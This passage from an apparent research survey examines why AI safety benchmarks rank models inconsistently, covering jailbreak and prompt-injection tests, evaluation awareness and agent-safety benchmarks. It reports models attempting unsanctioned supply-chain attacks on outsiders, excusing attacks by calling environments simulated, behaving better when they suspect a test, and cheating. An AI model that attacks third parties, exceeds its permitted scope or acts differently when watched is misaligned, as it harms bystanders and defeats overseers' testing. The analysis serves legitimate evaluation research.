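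A longer test also gives the attacker more attempts. The rewriting strategy had an average compliance rate of 75%, compared with about 28% for each of the other two, even though the tested model saw only one message at a time. A model that fails more often in a ten-turn test may therefore just be likely to fail at least once in ten tries, rather than being particularly weak in long conversations.

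The results also depend on which model acts as the attacker. When Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with DeepSeek-V3 on a smaller set of 50 goals, the average success rate of gradual escalation rose from 25% to 69%. The increase varied by target model, so the rankings in the table may hold only for attackers similar to GPT-4o.

### How recognising a test could change a ranking

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises it is being tested, whether or not it says so. If one model recognises tests more often than another and behaves better when it does, an artificial test will make it look safer than it is.

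Suppose model A misbehaves in 10% of situations it takes to be real and model B in 6%, and that neither misbehaves when it recognises a test. If model A recognises 80% of tests and model B recognises 10%, model A misbehaves in 2% of tests and model B in 5.4%. Model A looks safer in the tests, although model B is safer in use. If model A recognised only 40% of tests, it would misbehave in 6% of them and the ranking would be correct.

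So a difference in awareness reverses a ranking only if it changes the models' behavior by more than the real gap between them.

A model that suspects its conduct is being tested may behave better than it would in use, which could lead a study to underestimate misconduct. But if the model concludes that the people and computers around it are simulated, it may behave worse because nobody would get hurt, and the study could then overestimate misconduct. For this reason, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) measured the two beliefs separately in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*.

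### How much awareness differs between models

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave four models simulated tasks as a research assistant inside Anthropic, with opportunities to sabotage safety research (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases, or 36.3% when it could reason before answering. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so about half as often, in 12.7% and 17.1% of cases.

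These figures count only what the models wrote. When the researchers asked the models directly, Opus was slightly better than Sonnet at telling tests from real use, although it had mentioned tests less often. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers could not read its reasoning.

The study also tried to make the tests harder to recognise by copying the tools and message patterns of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It compared the results with records of the institute's own use of the agent. On ordinary coding tasks, the best model picked out the test only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The realistic environment helped less on the sabotage tasks, where the models could still tell the difference, often because so much was at stake.

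The human reviewers found no clear case of sabotage by any of the four models, so the sabotage tasks could not show whether awareness changes how the models rank.

The institute's later studies did find misconduct. They followed an incident in July 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos 5 was taking part in a hacking exercise and tried to insert malicious code into the software project of a real person who had nothing to do with it. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, built 100 simulated exercises with a similar temptation. In each, earlier attempts to solve the exercise had failed, and the model appeared to have internet access. Another model simulated all the websites and people, so no attack could do real harm. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models on these exercises, without the safeguards that normally block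 hacking:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Stated that its tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% |

GPT-6 Astra stands out for its doubts about the environment, but the pattern is different for whether models suspected that their conduct was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of runs. The newer Claude models raised it far more often, and they had much lower attack rates.

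A low attack rate can also have causes unrelated to awareness. When the models did not attack, GPT-5.5's reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, such as the difficulty of creating an account, while GPT-5.6 Sol's mostly cited harm or the limits of the task. In an exercise with fewer obstacles, GPT-5.5 might attack more often than Sol, which would reverse their order.

### Whether awareness changes behaviour

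GPT-6 Astra sometimes justified attacking by saying that the environment was simulated, but that may have been an excuse. In one run, it dismissed a 64-character string as fake, saying the string had only 63 characters.

Järviniemi and colleagues tested this possibility on Mythos 5 with a simulated reconstruction of the July incident. They edited the model's notes in up to 16 places to indicate that the owner of the software project was a real person outside the exercise. With more edits, Mythos 5 more often answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. Yet it continued the attack in all 25 runs with the full set of edits. A mistaken belief that the target was simulated therefore does not seem to explain its behaviour, unless its answers to direct questions differ from the beliefs it acts on.

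A questionnaire would have missed the differences between models in this experiment. All seven models usually said that continuing would harm real people, at least after their notes made this clear. Six of them often continued anyway, but Opus 5.5 did not. As in the first turn of MultiTurnPSB, the easier test shows a near-tie between models that behave very differently on a harder one.

Models can also believe they are in a simulation outside artificial tests. During the July incident, Mythos 5 described its target as simulated when it was real. OpenAI has reported such beliefs in 0.76% of its internal use of its models. A buyer should therefore not dismiss misconduct just because the model thought nobody would get hurt.

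There is weaker evidence that models behave better because they suspect a conduct test. Järviniemi and colleagues read the models' reasoning in the reconstruction and found that Opus 5.5 suspected such a test more often, and that models that suspected one generally did not attack. But a cautious model might both think about tests more and attack less, without one causing the other. The researchers could not tell whether the newer Claude models attacked less because of better dispositions or greater awareness of being tested.

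Awareness would explain the whole improvement from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 only if it prevented an attack in about 60% of all runs, but a much smaller effect could change the ranking. If awareness prevented attacks by Mythos 5.1 in just 7% of runs, its attack rate without awareness would be slightly higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's measured 7%. Sol's rate may also be too high or too low, since Sol sometimes doubted the environment.

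Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, had the same difficulty with GPT-6 Astra. According to Transformer, a news site about AI, Apollo concluded that the model's low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence about its alignment, because its awareness of being tested was higher. OpenAI acknowledges in the model's system card, the safety report published with it, that this awareness limits the conclusions it can draw from its alignment tests. The card also reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, which makes it harder to compare the two models' awareness by reading their reasoning.

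The next version raises the same problem. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the new system card as reporting more signs that the model detected it was being evaluated. If models behave better when they detect an evaluation, equal scores could hide a decline in alignment.

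### Opposite results for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

Two tests of these models give opposite rankings. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model that faces a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its intended scope. The institute's exercises tempt models in a similar way:

| Went beyond the permitted targets | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test | 48% | 0% |
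| UK institute's test | 7% | 32% |

The second row counts only attempts to deliver malicious code, the most severe kind of misconduct in the institute's test. The reversal is unlikely to be due to chance. The institute's gap is about 4.7 standard errors even if each of its 100 exercises counts only once, and OpenAI's 48-point gap would be convincing with as few as 25 runs per model.

Awareness could explain either half of the reversal. Astra may have behaved well in OpenAI's test because it recognised that its conduct was being tested, and badly in the institute's because it thought its targets were simulated. It called its tool results fabricated in 89% of the institute's runs and attacked in 32%, so all its attacks could have come from runs in which it held that belief. If Sol's rate is accurate, the belief would have to account for about four in five of Astra's attacks to explain the whole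 gap between the two models. Souly and colleagues think awareness may have contributed to Astra's higher rate, but they cannot say how much.

The tests also differ in ways unrelated to awareness. Attacking a stranger's software project is a different act from going beyond a target in OpenAI's test, and a model could be more willing to do one than the other. OpenAI designed its test in response to an earlier incident, and Astra's training may have covered similar situations better than those in the institute's exercises.

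The wording of the instructions may matter even more. The institute's exercises listed the permitted networks but did not explicitly rule out the rest of the internet. The researchers added one sentence saying that anything not listed was out of scope to the ten exercises that had most often led Astra to attack in early testing. Astra then tried to deliver malicious code in 4 of 49 runs, down from 26 of 50. If OpenAI's test states its limits more clearly, that alone could explain much of the difference in Astra's results. The study gives no figures for Sol with the extra sentence, so it is unclear which model would then do better.

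## Different benchmarks for the same kind of safety

OpenAI and the UK institute may have ranked GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in opposite orders because their tests measured different properties. The same may be true of any two benchmarks that disagree. Their disagreement is an effect of the method only if both measure the same property.

Measuring several traits by several methods each, as Campbell and Fiske proposed in 1959, can show whether a ranking reflects the property or the test. Scores for one property should agree across different tests, and more closely than scores for different properties from the same test. If they don't, the ranking depends more on the test than on the property.

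### Four benchmarks for agents

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve models on four benchmarks. AgentHarm gives an agent openly malicious tasks, such as fraud or harassment, and measures how much of them it carries out. AgentDojo gives the agent a harmless task, such as paying a bill, but hides an attacker's instruction in the data the agent reads, for example to send money to another account. This attack is called prompt injection. InjecAgent also tests it, with attacks that do direct harm or steal data. ODCV-Bench pressures the agent to reach a performance target and checks whether it breaks ethical, legal or safety rules to get there.

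These are the results for seven of the models:

| Unsafe results | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 4% | 50% | 0% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20% | 97% | 0% | 30% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | not completed | 92% | 42% | 16% |

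xAI's Grok 4.20 is the least safe model on AgentHarm and the safest on AgentDojo. It is 68 points behind Opus 4.6 on AgentHarm and 60 points ahead of it on AgentDojo. Both gaps are more than nine standard errors, so chance cannot explain them. But the benchmarks measure different things. An agent that does whatever its user asks and ignores everyone else would do badly on AgentHarm and well on AgentDojo. A company that trusts its own staff but lets the agent read strangers' emails might reasonably prefer such an agent.

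xAI's own *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) gives different rates, 30% on AgentHarm and 33% on AgentDojo. With these rates, Grok would still rank last on AgentHarm and first on AgentDojo. But its two AgentHarm rates are 44 points apart, while the other ten models with AgentHarm results all lie within 16 points of one another. The two teams may have used different tasks, judges or settings. xAI (2025) reported at most 14% on AgentHarm and 5% on AgentDojo for the earlier Grok 4.1. Both rates rose in Grok 4.20, so the two kinds of safety do not always trade off against each other.

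### How little the four rankings agreed

For the eleven models with complete results, Kendall's W was 0.10 (p = 0.94). Li and colleagues conclude that the rankings are no more alike than random ones. Four random rankings have an average W of 0.25, so these four agreed slightly less than chance would predict. Recalculating W from the published scores gives 0.15, or 0.19 with the usual correction for ties, both below 0.25.

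The four properties could still be related despite such a low W. On InjecAgent, ten of the eleven models scored zero and Grok's 2% is a single successful attack, so this benchmark hardly ranks the models. On AgentHarm, ten of the eleven scored between 4% and 20%, or 2 to 10 tasks out of 50, and many of those differences could be due to chance. With four rankings of eleven models, W would have to reach about 0.46 to be significant, so the test could easily miss moderate agreement.

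Of the four benchmarks, only AgentDojo and InjecAgent test the same property. Every AgentDojo attack succeeded against GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while no InjecAgent attack did. Llama 4 Maverick is 42 points behind Opus on InjecAgent but 8 points ahead of it on AgentDojo. If the test cases are independent, these gaps are about 6 and 4.7 standard errors, large enough to pass the Gail-Simon test even after correcting for every combination of two models and two benchmarks. This would be a real reversal in the ranking of the two models, provided that the AgentDojo scores are right.

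There is some reason to doubt these results. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, the guide to a public version of the benchmark, lists attack success rates of 8.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 31.4% for GPT-4o, so it would be surprising if attacks always worked on much newer models from the same companies. Li and colleagues suggest that highly capable agents follow all instructions, including an attacker's, and point out that the ranking was similar across AgentDojo's simulated workplaces. But a scoring error would also produce the same ranking in every workplace.

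The most obvious explanation is a reversed scale. Li and colleagues calculated attack success as 1 minus a "security" score. The guide describes this score as whether the agent avoided the attacker's goal, but then equates it with the attack success rate, which is the opposite. If the published AgentDojo scores were reversed, Opus would have an attack success rate of 0% instead of 100%, its ranking reversal with Llama would disappear, and W would rise to about 0.56 (p ≈ 0.01). xAI's figure of 33% for Grok counts against this explanation because it is closer to the published 40% than to the reversed 60%. The study's main conclusion depends on whether the scores were reversed, which remains unresolved.

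### A trade-off that disappeared

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, July 2026) is an audit that contains a failed replication. It compared AgentHarm with R-Judge, in which a model reads records of what other agents did and judges whether each record is unsafe. One R-Judge measure, specificity, is the share of harmless records that the model calls harmless.

Across 18 models, there was almost no rank correlation between AgentHarm safety and specificity (+0.02). Among the first seven of those models, the correlation was −0.64, so models that did less harm as agents tended to raise more false alarms as judges. That looked like a trade-off, which general over-caution could have explained.

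Seven models were never enough to establish a trade-off. To find the margin of error of a correlation r, statisticians convert it to

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n models. For r = −0.64, z is −0.76. With seven models the standard error is 0.5, so the 95% interval for z runs from −1.74 to 0.22. Converted back, the interval for the correlation runs from −0.94 to +0.22. The data were therefore compatible with an almost perfect trade-off and also with a weak relationship in the opposite direction.

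With 18 models, the interval is −0.45 to +0.48, which excludes the original estimate but is consistent with a moderate correlation in either direction. Narrowing it to 0.2 on each side of zero would take nearly 100 models. With only five models, as in Gringras's format experiment, the interval around an observed correlation of zero would be −0.88 to +0.88. The formula is approximate for rank correlations and treats models from the same developer as independent, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

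Wang and colleagues checked this by drawing random sets of seven from their 18 models. A quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. The correlation across all 18 models is also fragile, ranging from −0.22 to +0.39 depending on which single developer is left out.

A second correlation in the audit also shrank. Among the original 21 models, those with more knowledge tended to do worse on a test of whether they would blackmail people or leak secrets in fictional scenarios (r = −0.44). Among 19 further models, the correlation was +0.07. The evidence for a real change is weaker in this case, because the interval for the difference between the original and combined sets includes zero.

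### When two tests do agree

The differences in how the audit's benchmarks ranked the 18 models must come mainly from what the benchmarks measure and how they score it, not from having too few questions. When the researchers split each benchmark's questions into random halves, the two halves ranked the models almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.93.

AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can score well because it is incapable rather than cautious. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the weakest models, had the best AgentHarm score of the 18. It also had the worst specificity, since it classified 96% of the harmless records as unsafe.

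R-Judge's main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. A program that always answers "unsafe" scores 2p/(1 + p), where p is the fraction of records that are unsafe. In R-Judge p is 0.527, so this program would score 0.690 and beat five of the 21 models the researchers tested. OpenAI's o3-mini, which labeled 97% of the harmless records safe, scored only 0.702.

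Safety scores on AgentHarm did correlate with those on one other test, in which Wang and colleagues gave models forbidden requests wrapped in three published jailbreaks (prompts designed to overcome refusals). After adjustment for general knowledge, the correlation was +0.72 across 19 models, with a 95% interval from +0.17 to +0.97. AgentHarm uses an agent with tools and the other test uses plain chat, but both measure whether a model complies with harmful requests. So quite different methods can rank models similarly when they measure the same narrow property.

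### Five sets of prompts and five scorers

Most comparisons of benchmarks change the prompts and the scoring together. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) varied them separately. They took five benchmarks of harmful requests, all with categories drawn from the usage policies of major AI companies. They ran thirteen open models once on each prompt, then scored every response with all five benchmarks' scorers (a scorer is the judge model together with its instructions, scale and threshold).

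For a typical model, the unsafe rate varied with a standard deviation of 15.5 points when the scorer changed and 9.9 points when the prompts changed. This difference is only suggestive, since the scorer had the larger effect for just 8 of the 13 models (p = 0.05). The scorer from the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark rated 97% of the responses to that benchmark's prompts unsafe, while the other four scorers rated between 12% and 45% of them unsafe. The rankings exclude this scorer because it barely distinguished between models.

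That left 20 combinations of prompts and scorer. Google's Gemma 2 always ranked among the three safest models. Two models whose makers had removed their tendency to refuse always ranked among the four least safe. The seven models with average ranks between 5.9 and 10.5 had standard deviations in rank of 1.3 to 2.6 places, compared with at most 0.8 for the six most stable models. One model, fine-tuned for finance, had ranks spread over nine places.

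Middle ranks are less stable partly because a model in the middle can move in both directions, while the safest model can only fall. The gaps between middle models are also usually smaller, so a scorer that is slightly harsher on one model can change the order. Some of the movement is due to chance, because each model answered each prompt only once and a range over 20 combinations is set by the most extreme results.

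Khan and Hadfield-Menell then applied Campbell and Fiske's check to ten categories of harm. These are the average correlations between model rankings for six of them:

| Category | Same category, different benchmarks | Different categories, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Adult content | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Malware | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.39 | 0.72 |
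| Political campaigning | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Privacy | 0.29 | 0.69 |

The benchmarks all give much the same answer about which model is least likely to help with fraud. For privacy, the choice of benchmark matters more than the category. Many of the prompts the scorers disagreed on were borderline. Some were about how a person might react if someone collected their travel history without consent, and the scorers differed on whether discussing this counts as unsafe.

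Only four of the ten categories pass the check, and even fraud passes by just 0.03. The benchmarks rank models similarly on fraud, but a model's rank on fraud is also close to its rank on adult content or malware. For plain requests like these, the tests seem to measure a general willingness to comply rather than a separate property for each category.

### Fifty-six benchmarks

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, using 53 models and 56 benchmarks. They labelled each benchmark with the concept it is meant to measure. Four labels were for capability (such as reasoning and knowledge) and seven were for safety (such as refusal, bias and privacy). They dropped eight benchmarks that barely distinguished between the models or had formatting problems.

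Benchmarks with the same label usually ranked the models similarly if they tested capabilities, but often did not if they tested safety. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many of the correlations between benchmarks were close to zero or negative.

The researchers found the same contrast in the answers to individual questions. They hid a fifth of the results for each pair of benchmarks and tried to predict them, first assuming that each model had one ability shared by both benchmarks and then assuming a separate ability for each. Assuming separate abilities improved the predictions nearly three times as much for safety benchmarks with the same label as for capability benchmarks that shared a label, although both improvements were small. The largest improvement came from pairing a refusal benchmark with one that penalises refusing harmless requests. Models that do well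 on one tend to do badly on the other, so averaging them into a single "safety" score hides this conflict.

Some of the disagreement comes from method. Two benchmarks ranked the models more similarly if they shared a scoring format, and this effect was about twice as strong as the effect of sharing a label. When Desai and colleagues grouped the formats only by whether they use a judge model, the effect of a shared label disappeared. Similarly, a benchmark's results for gender bias were closer to its own results for racial bias than to another benchmark's results for gender bias.

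This does not cleanly measure the method's effect, because nobody tested every concept in every format. The labels are also broad, so two benchmarks labelled "bias" may test quite different behaviour and could disagree without either being flawed. Desai and colleagues make the same point, and do not take low correlations as proof that the benchmarks are bad.

A benchmark can also measure something other than what its name suggests. On average, accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. A prejudiced model might answer "John", but so might one that misses that the passage doesn't give the answer. Some of the BBQ reversals between formats and scaffolds may therefore reflect differences in how well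 models read a question under each method, rather than in how prejudiced they are.

### A general alignment factor

Petrova and Burden (2026) provide the best evidence that safety is a single property. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, they tested 24 models in 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, including honesty under pressure, manipulation, privacy protection and acceptance of shutdown. Claude Opus 4.5 scored the responses from 1 to 5.

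Models that did well on one behaviour tended to do well on the others. Across pairs of behaviours, 95% of the correlations were positive, and the average was 0.54. In a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted averages that capture most of the variation, the first component explained 60.2% of the variation and the second only 7.8%. Petrova and Burden compare this to the general factor in human intelligence tests. Only self-preservation did not fit, as it had a slight negative relationship with the general factor.

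The factor partly reflects capability. Its correlation with a general index of capabilities was 0.72 in the 19 models with data, so the two share about half of their variation. The factor is therefore probably less useful for comparing two equally capable models than the 60% suggests, though the correlation falls well short of showing that the factor reflects only capability.

The factor may also partly reflect the method. All 37 behaviours had the same judge, the same five-point scale and similar scenarios, so a judge biased towards a model's style would raise that model's scores on all of them. The judge, Claude 4.5 Opus, was itself one of the two top models, and the other was Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Human raters agreed well with the judge on 50 scenarios (r = 0.84), and Petrova and Burden found hardly any favouritism towards Claude models, so stylistic bias is unlikely to explain the whole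 factor. Still, Khan and Hadfield-Menell also found high correlations between different harms within one benchmark, and for privacy most of that correlation disappeared when the benchmark changed.

### How ranks can change despite a common factor

Many pairs of models can change order from one behaviour to another even when a strong common factor underlies the scores. If scores on two behaviours are normally distributed with a correlation of r, the chance that a random pair of models is ranked in opposite orders is arccos(r)/π. For r = 0.54, this is 32%, so with 24 models, about 88 of the 276 pairs would change order between two typical behaviours.

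Suppose each score is the sum of a model's general safety and a part specific to the behaviour, and general safety accounts for 54% of the variance. If two models differ in general safety by 2 standard deviations of the scores, the safer one will score lower on only about 2% of behaviours. If they differ by 0.2 standard deviations, it will score lower on about 42%. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found this pattern, with stable ranks at the extremes and unstable ones in the middle.

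The middle of Petrova and Burden's own ranking is just as crowded. The models in places 6 to 18 all have average scores between 3.45 and 4.00. Grok 4.1 is eighth by the share of scenarios it passed, but eleventh by average score. Both rankings use the same responses and the same judge's scores, and differ only in how they summarise them.

Averaging over many behaviours makes the ranking much steadier, because the parts of the scores specific to each behaviour tend to cancel out. Petrova and Burden report an internal consistency of 0.978 for all 37 behaviours. This is roughly the correlation to expect between their average and the average of 37 other behaviours of the same kind. At that level, only about 7% of model pairs would change order. A broad average is therefore a better guide than any single benchmark for a buyer who wants a generally safe model, but a buyer with a specific worry,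 such as prompt injection, still needs a test of that property. The 7% assumes that both sets of behaviours use the same judge and format, and more pairs would probably change order if either differed.

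## Which features of a model predict its response to a method

The reversals described so far involve particular models. Llama 4 overtook DeepSeek V3.2 when Gringras switched from direct calls to map-reduce, but a buyer considering a newer Llama model needs to know whether it would respond the same way. Predicting this requires a moderator, a feature such as family, size or training that indicates how a model's score will change with the method.

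### One model per developer

A study with one model per developer cannot show which feature of a model determines its response to a method. Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 differ in family, age, training method and whether the public can download them. Any of these differences could explain why map-reduce made Opus more sycophantic and Llama less.

With so few models, a feature can also easily fit the results by chance. Map-reduce made two of the five models more sycophantic and three less. A random yes-or-no feature has a 1 in 16 chance of dividing the five models into the same two groups, so a researcher who tried 16 irrelevant features would expect one perfect match.

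Testers need several versions from each family to separate the effect of family from that of version. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared how often 44 model versions cheated. Family explained 30.6% of the variation, and randomly shuffled family labels explained as much only 1.3% of the time. Without seven versions whose results the study had reused, family explained 24.7%, which was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.10). All six Kimi versions cheated in 78% to 95% of episodes. Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, while the other Claude versions averaged 51%.

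Models in the same family with similar scores may still respond differently to a change of method. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that refusal and compliance rates varied less within the Llama and Qwen families than between them, but neither result was statistically significant (p = 0.07 and 0.14). Even a significant result would have shown only that family predicts a model's score, not how that score changes with the method.

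### Gemma 3 in short conversations

The best evidence that family predicts a response to a method comes from Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMT*. They gave 17 models 2,000 harmful requests with images, first as single prompts and then as the basis for conversations of two to eight turns. These are the results for ten of the models:

| Unsafe responses | Single prompt | Two turns | Rise (points) | Eight turns |
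|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.0% | 42.2% | +24.2 | 57.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 17.7% | 44.3% | +26.7 | 52.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 20.5% | 47.2% | +26.7 | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 35.8% | +20.4 | 50.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.5% | 32.2% | +14.7 | 42.8% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 15.9% | 33.0% | +17.1 | 49.6% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 10.7% | 19.1% | +8.4 | 42.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 20.8% | 32.9% | +12.1 | 48.7% |
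| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 21.8% | 38.6% | +16.9 | 51.3% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 13B | 29.7% | 38.0% | +8.3 | 53.7% |

The three Gemma models rose the most from one prompt to two turns. The other 14 rose by 1 to 20 points. If family made no difference, three given models would take the top three places only once in 680 times, but Zhu and colleagues singled out Gemma after seeing the results. The developer alone doesn't explain the pattern, because Gemini 2.0 Flash also comes from Google and rose much less. Size doesn't predict the rise either. In seven pairs of a small and a large model from the same series, the large one rose more in five and less in two.

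The effect is large enough to reverse a ranking. Gemma 3 27B was 9 points safer than LLaVA-NeXT 13B on single prompts and 9 points less safe after two turns. If the requests are independent, these gaps are about 6.7 and 5.9 standard errors, large enough to pass the Gail-Simon test easily. After four turns, the two models were equally safe.

The choice of requests might have exaggerated Gemma's rise. Zhu and colleagues included some requests that Gemma 3 4B had already refused as single prompts, which would make it look safer at the start. But they also included requests that Qwen2.5-VL 7B had refused, and that model rose by only 12 points. Gemma differs from the other models in how early it starts to comply. By eight turns, GPT-4o had risen by 35 points, slightly more than the two larger Gemma models.

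Evidence from other families is mixed. *Pattern Enhanced Multi-Turn Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that Gemini versions have nearly the same weaknesses across conversation patterns, with most correlations above 0.9. But Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni reacted very differently to high pressure in the ten-turn test described earlier. OpenAI's versions also differed in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), which found that GPT-4o was erratic at spotting a user's crisis but consistently cautious with advice, while GPT-5-mini showed the opposite pattern.

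### Fine-tuning for a special field

In Khan and Hadfield-Menell's crossed evaluation of thirteen open models, the three models with the least stable ranks had all been trained further for a specialized field. A finance model was the least stable, moving more than nine places. The medical model Meditron3 and another finance model each moved more than six.

Six of the thirteen models were fine-tunes, so by chance alone the three least stable models would all be fine-tunes 7% of the time. Most of the fine-tunes also ranked in the middle, where ranks are less stable anyway. If five of the seven middle models were fine-tunes, that probability rises to 29%. Fine-tuning could still make ranks less stable, for example by weakening refusals just enough to produce borderline answers that judges score differently, but the study did not test this.

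### Extended reasoning

Some models let the user switch extended reasoning on and off, so testers can measure its effect while the model's family, size and training stay the same. If reasoning helps on one kind of test and hurts on another, a reasoning model's rank will depend on the test.

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, put harmful requests to Qwen3 models of four sizes, measured in billions of parameters (B):

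| Unsafe answers | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 18.3% | 20.0% |

The increase for the 8B model just misses significance (p = 0.054). *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) also found more harmful answers with reasoning at every size of Qwen3 it tested, with the largest increase in the largest model. In *SafeRBench* (2025), reasoning made the smallest and largest models less safe but the mid-sized ones safer. In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026), three DeepSeek-R1 models were also much less safe with reasoning on.

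OpenAI's GPT-oss-120b did the opposite in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026). The test scatters pieces of a harmful purpose across a long text, and the model has to put them together. Its safety score was 27.0% with low reasoning effort, 64.6% with medium and 80.4% with high. A model that reasons little may miss harm that is spread out this way, whereas the harm in a plain request is obvious. The difference from Qwen3 may therefore come from the test rather than the model family.

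*Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested several model families on the same 1,044 robot planning tasks, such as putting down a knife when a child is nearby. Reasoning raised the share of safe plans by 37.4 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp but lowered it by 4.9 and 12.5 points for two Qwen3 models. The effect of reasoning depended on the model, but much of it reflected planning competence, because a plan had to work to count as safe. DeepSeek's share of working plans rose by 47.8 points, while its rate of avoiding danger across all plans, including those that failed, rose only from 46.4% to 56.7%.

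A temporary drop in refusal during reasoning is a possible mechanism for the harmful effect. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) tracked a measure of refusal while four models reasoned. The measure started high, fell, and recovered towards the end. However, models from different families all showed this drop, so it does not explain why families differ.

Switching reasoning off does not remove it entirely. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) found that Qwen3-8B still wrote an average of 4,062 tokens on a set of hard mathematics problems with reasoning off, compared with 11,394 with it on. Studies that rely on the switch may therefore understate the effect of reasoning. Comparing separate reasoning and non-reasoning models is even less reliable, because they also differ in training. In *DeepSight* (2026), reasoning models averaged 11.6% on a test of manipulation, against about 30%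 for other models, but three of the reasoning models scored above 94% on a test of whether models fake good behaviour.

### The score before the change

Gringras also found that, across 23 combinations of model and benchmark, higher direct scores went with larger losses under map-reduce (rank correlation ρ = −0.41, p = 0.0495).

This may be little more than arithmetic. The change is the map-reduce score minus the direct score, so the direct score appears on both sides of the comparison. If the two sets of scores are equally spread and have a correlation of r, the correlation between the direct score and the change is

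−√((1 − r)/2)

This gives −0.41 when r is 0.66. Any imperfect agreement between the two methods would therefore produce a negative correlation. Regression to the mean and ceiling effects contribute to this correlation. The p-value also treats the 23 combinations as independent, although they come from only six models.

Even a real effect of this kind might not change the ranking. If the drop under map-reduce grows by half a point for each extra point of direct score, a model that leads by 10 points on direct score will still lead by 5 under map-reduce.

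### Passing on the user's views

A more promising moderator is a habit that Gringras measured in the map-reduce runs on sycophancy. When a model splits up a question, it may mention the user's politics, values or opinions in the sub-questions:

| Resisted the user's opinion | Direct | Map-reduce, views not mentioned | Map-reduce, views mentioned | How often views were mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
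| Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 46.0% | 18.7% | 50.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 47.0% | 42.3% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 34.8% | 27.2% | 58.0% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 35.0% | 29.5% | 29.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 35.8% | 12.4% | 25.8% |

The more often a model mentioned the user's views, the more sycophantic it became under map-reduce (ρ = 0.90). The published p-value of 0.037 relies on an approximation that is poor for five models. Of the 120 possible orders of five models, 10 give a correlation at least this strong in either direction, so the exact p-value is 0.083. The direct scores alone predict the changes with a correlation of 0.70, and five models are too few to separate the two explanations.

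The individual answers give some support to the mechanism. The odds of a sycophantic answer were 67% higher for each additional kind of view mentioned, while details such as the user's job or age made no clear difference. But these comparisons are between different questions, and a question about politics may be both hard to split up without mentioning politics and hard to answer independently. Removing the views from the sub-questions and running them again would have tested the mechanism directly, but Gringras did not do this.

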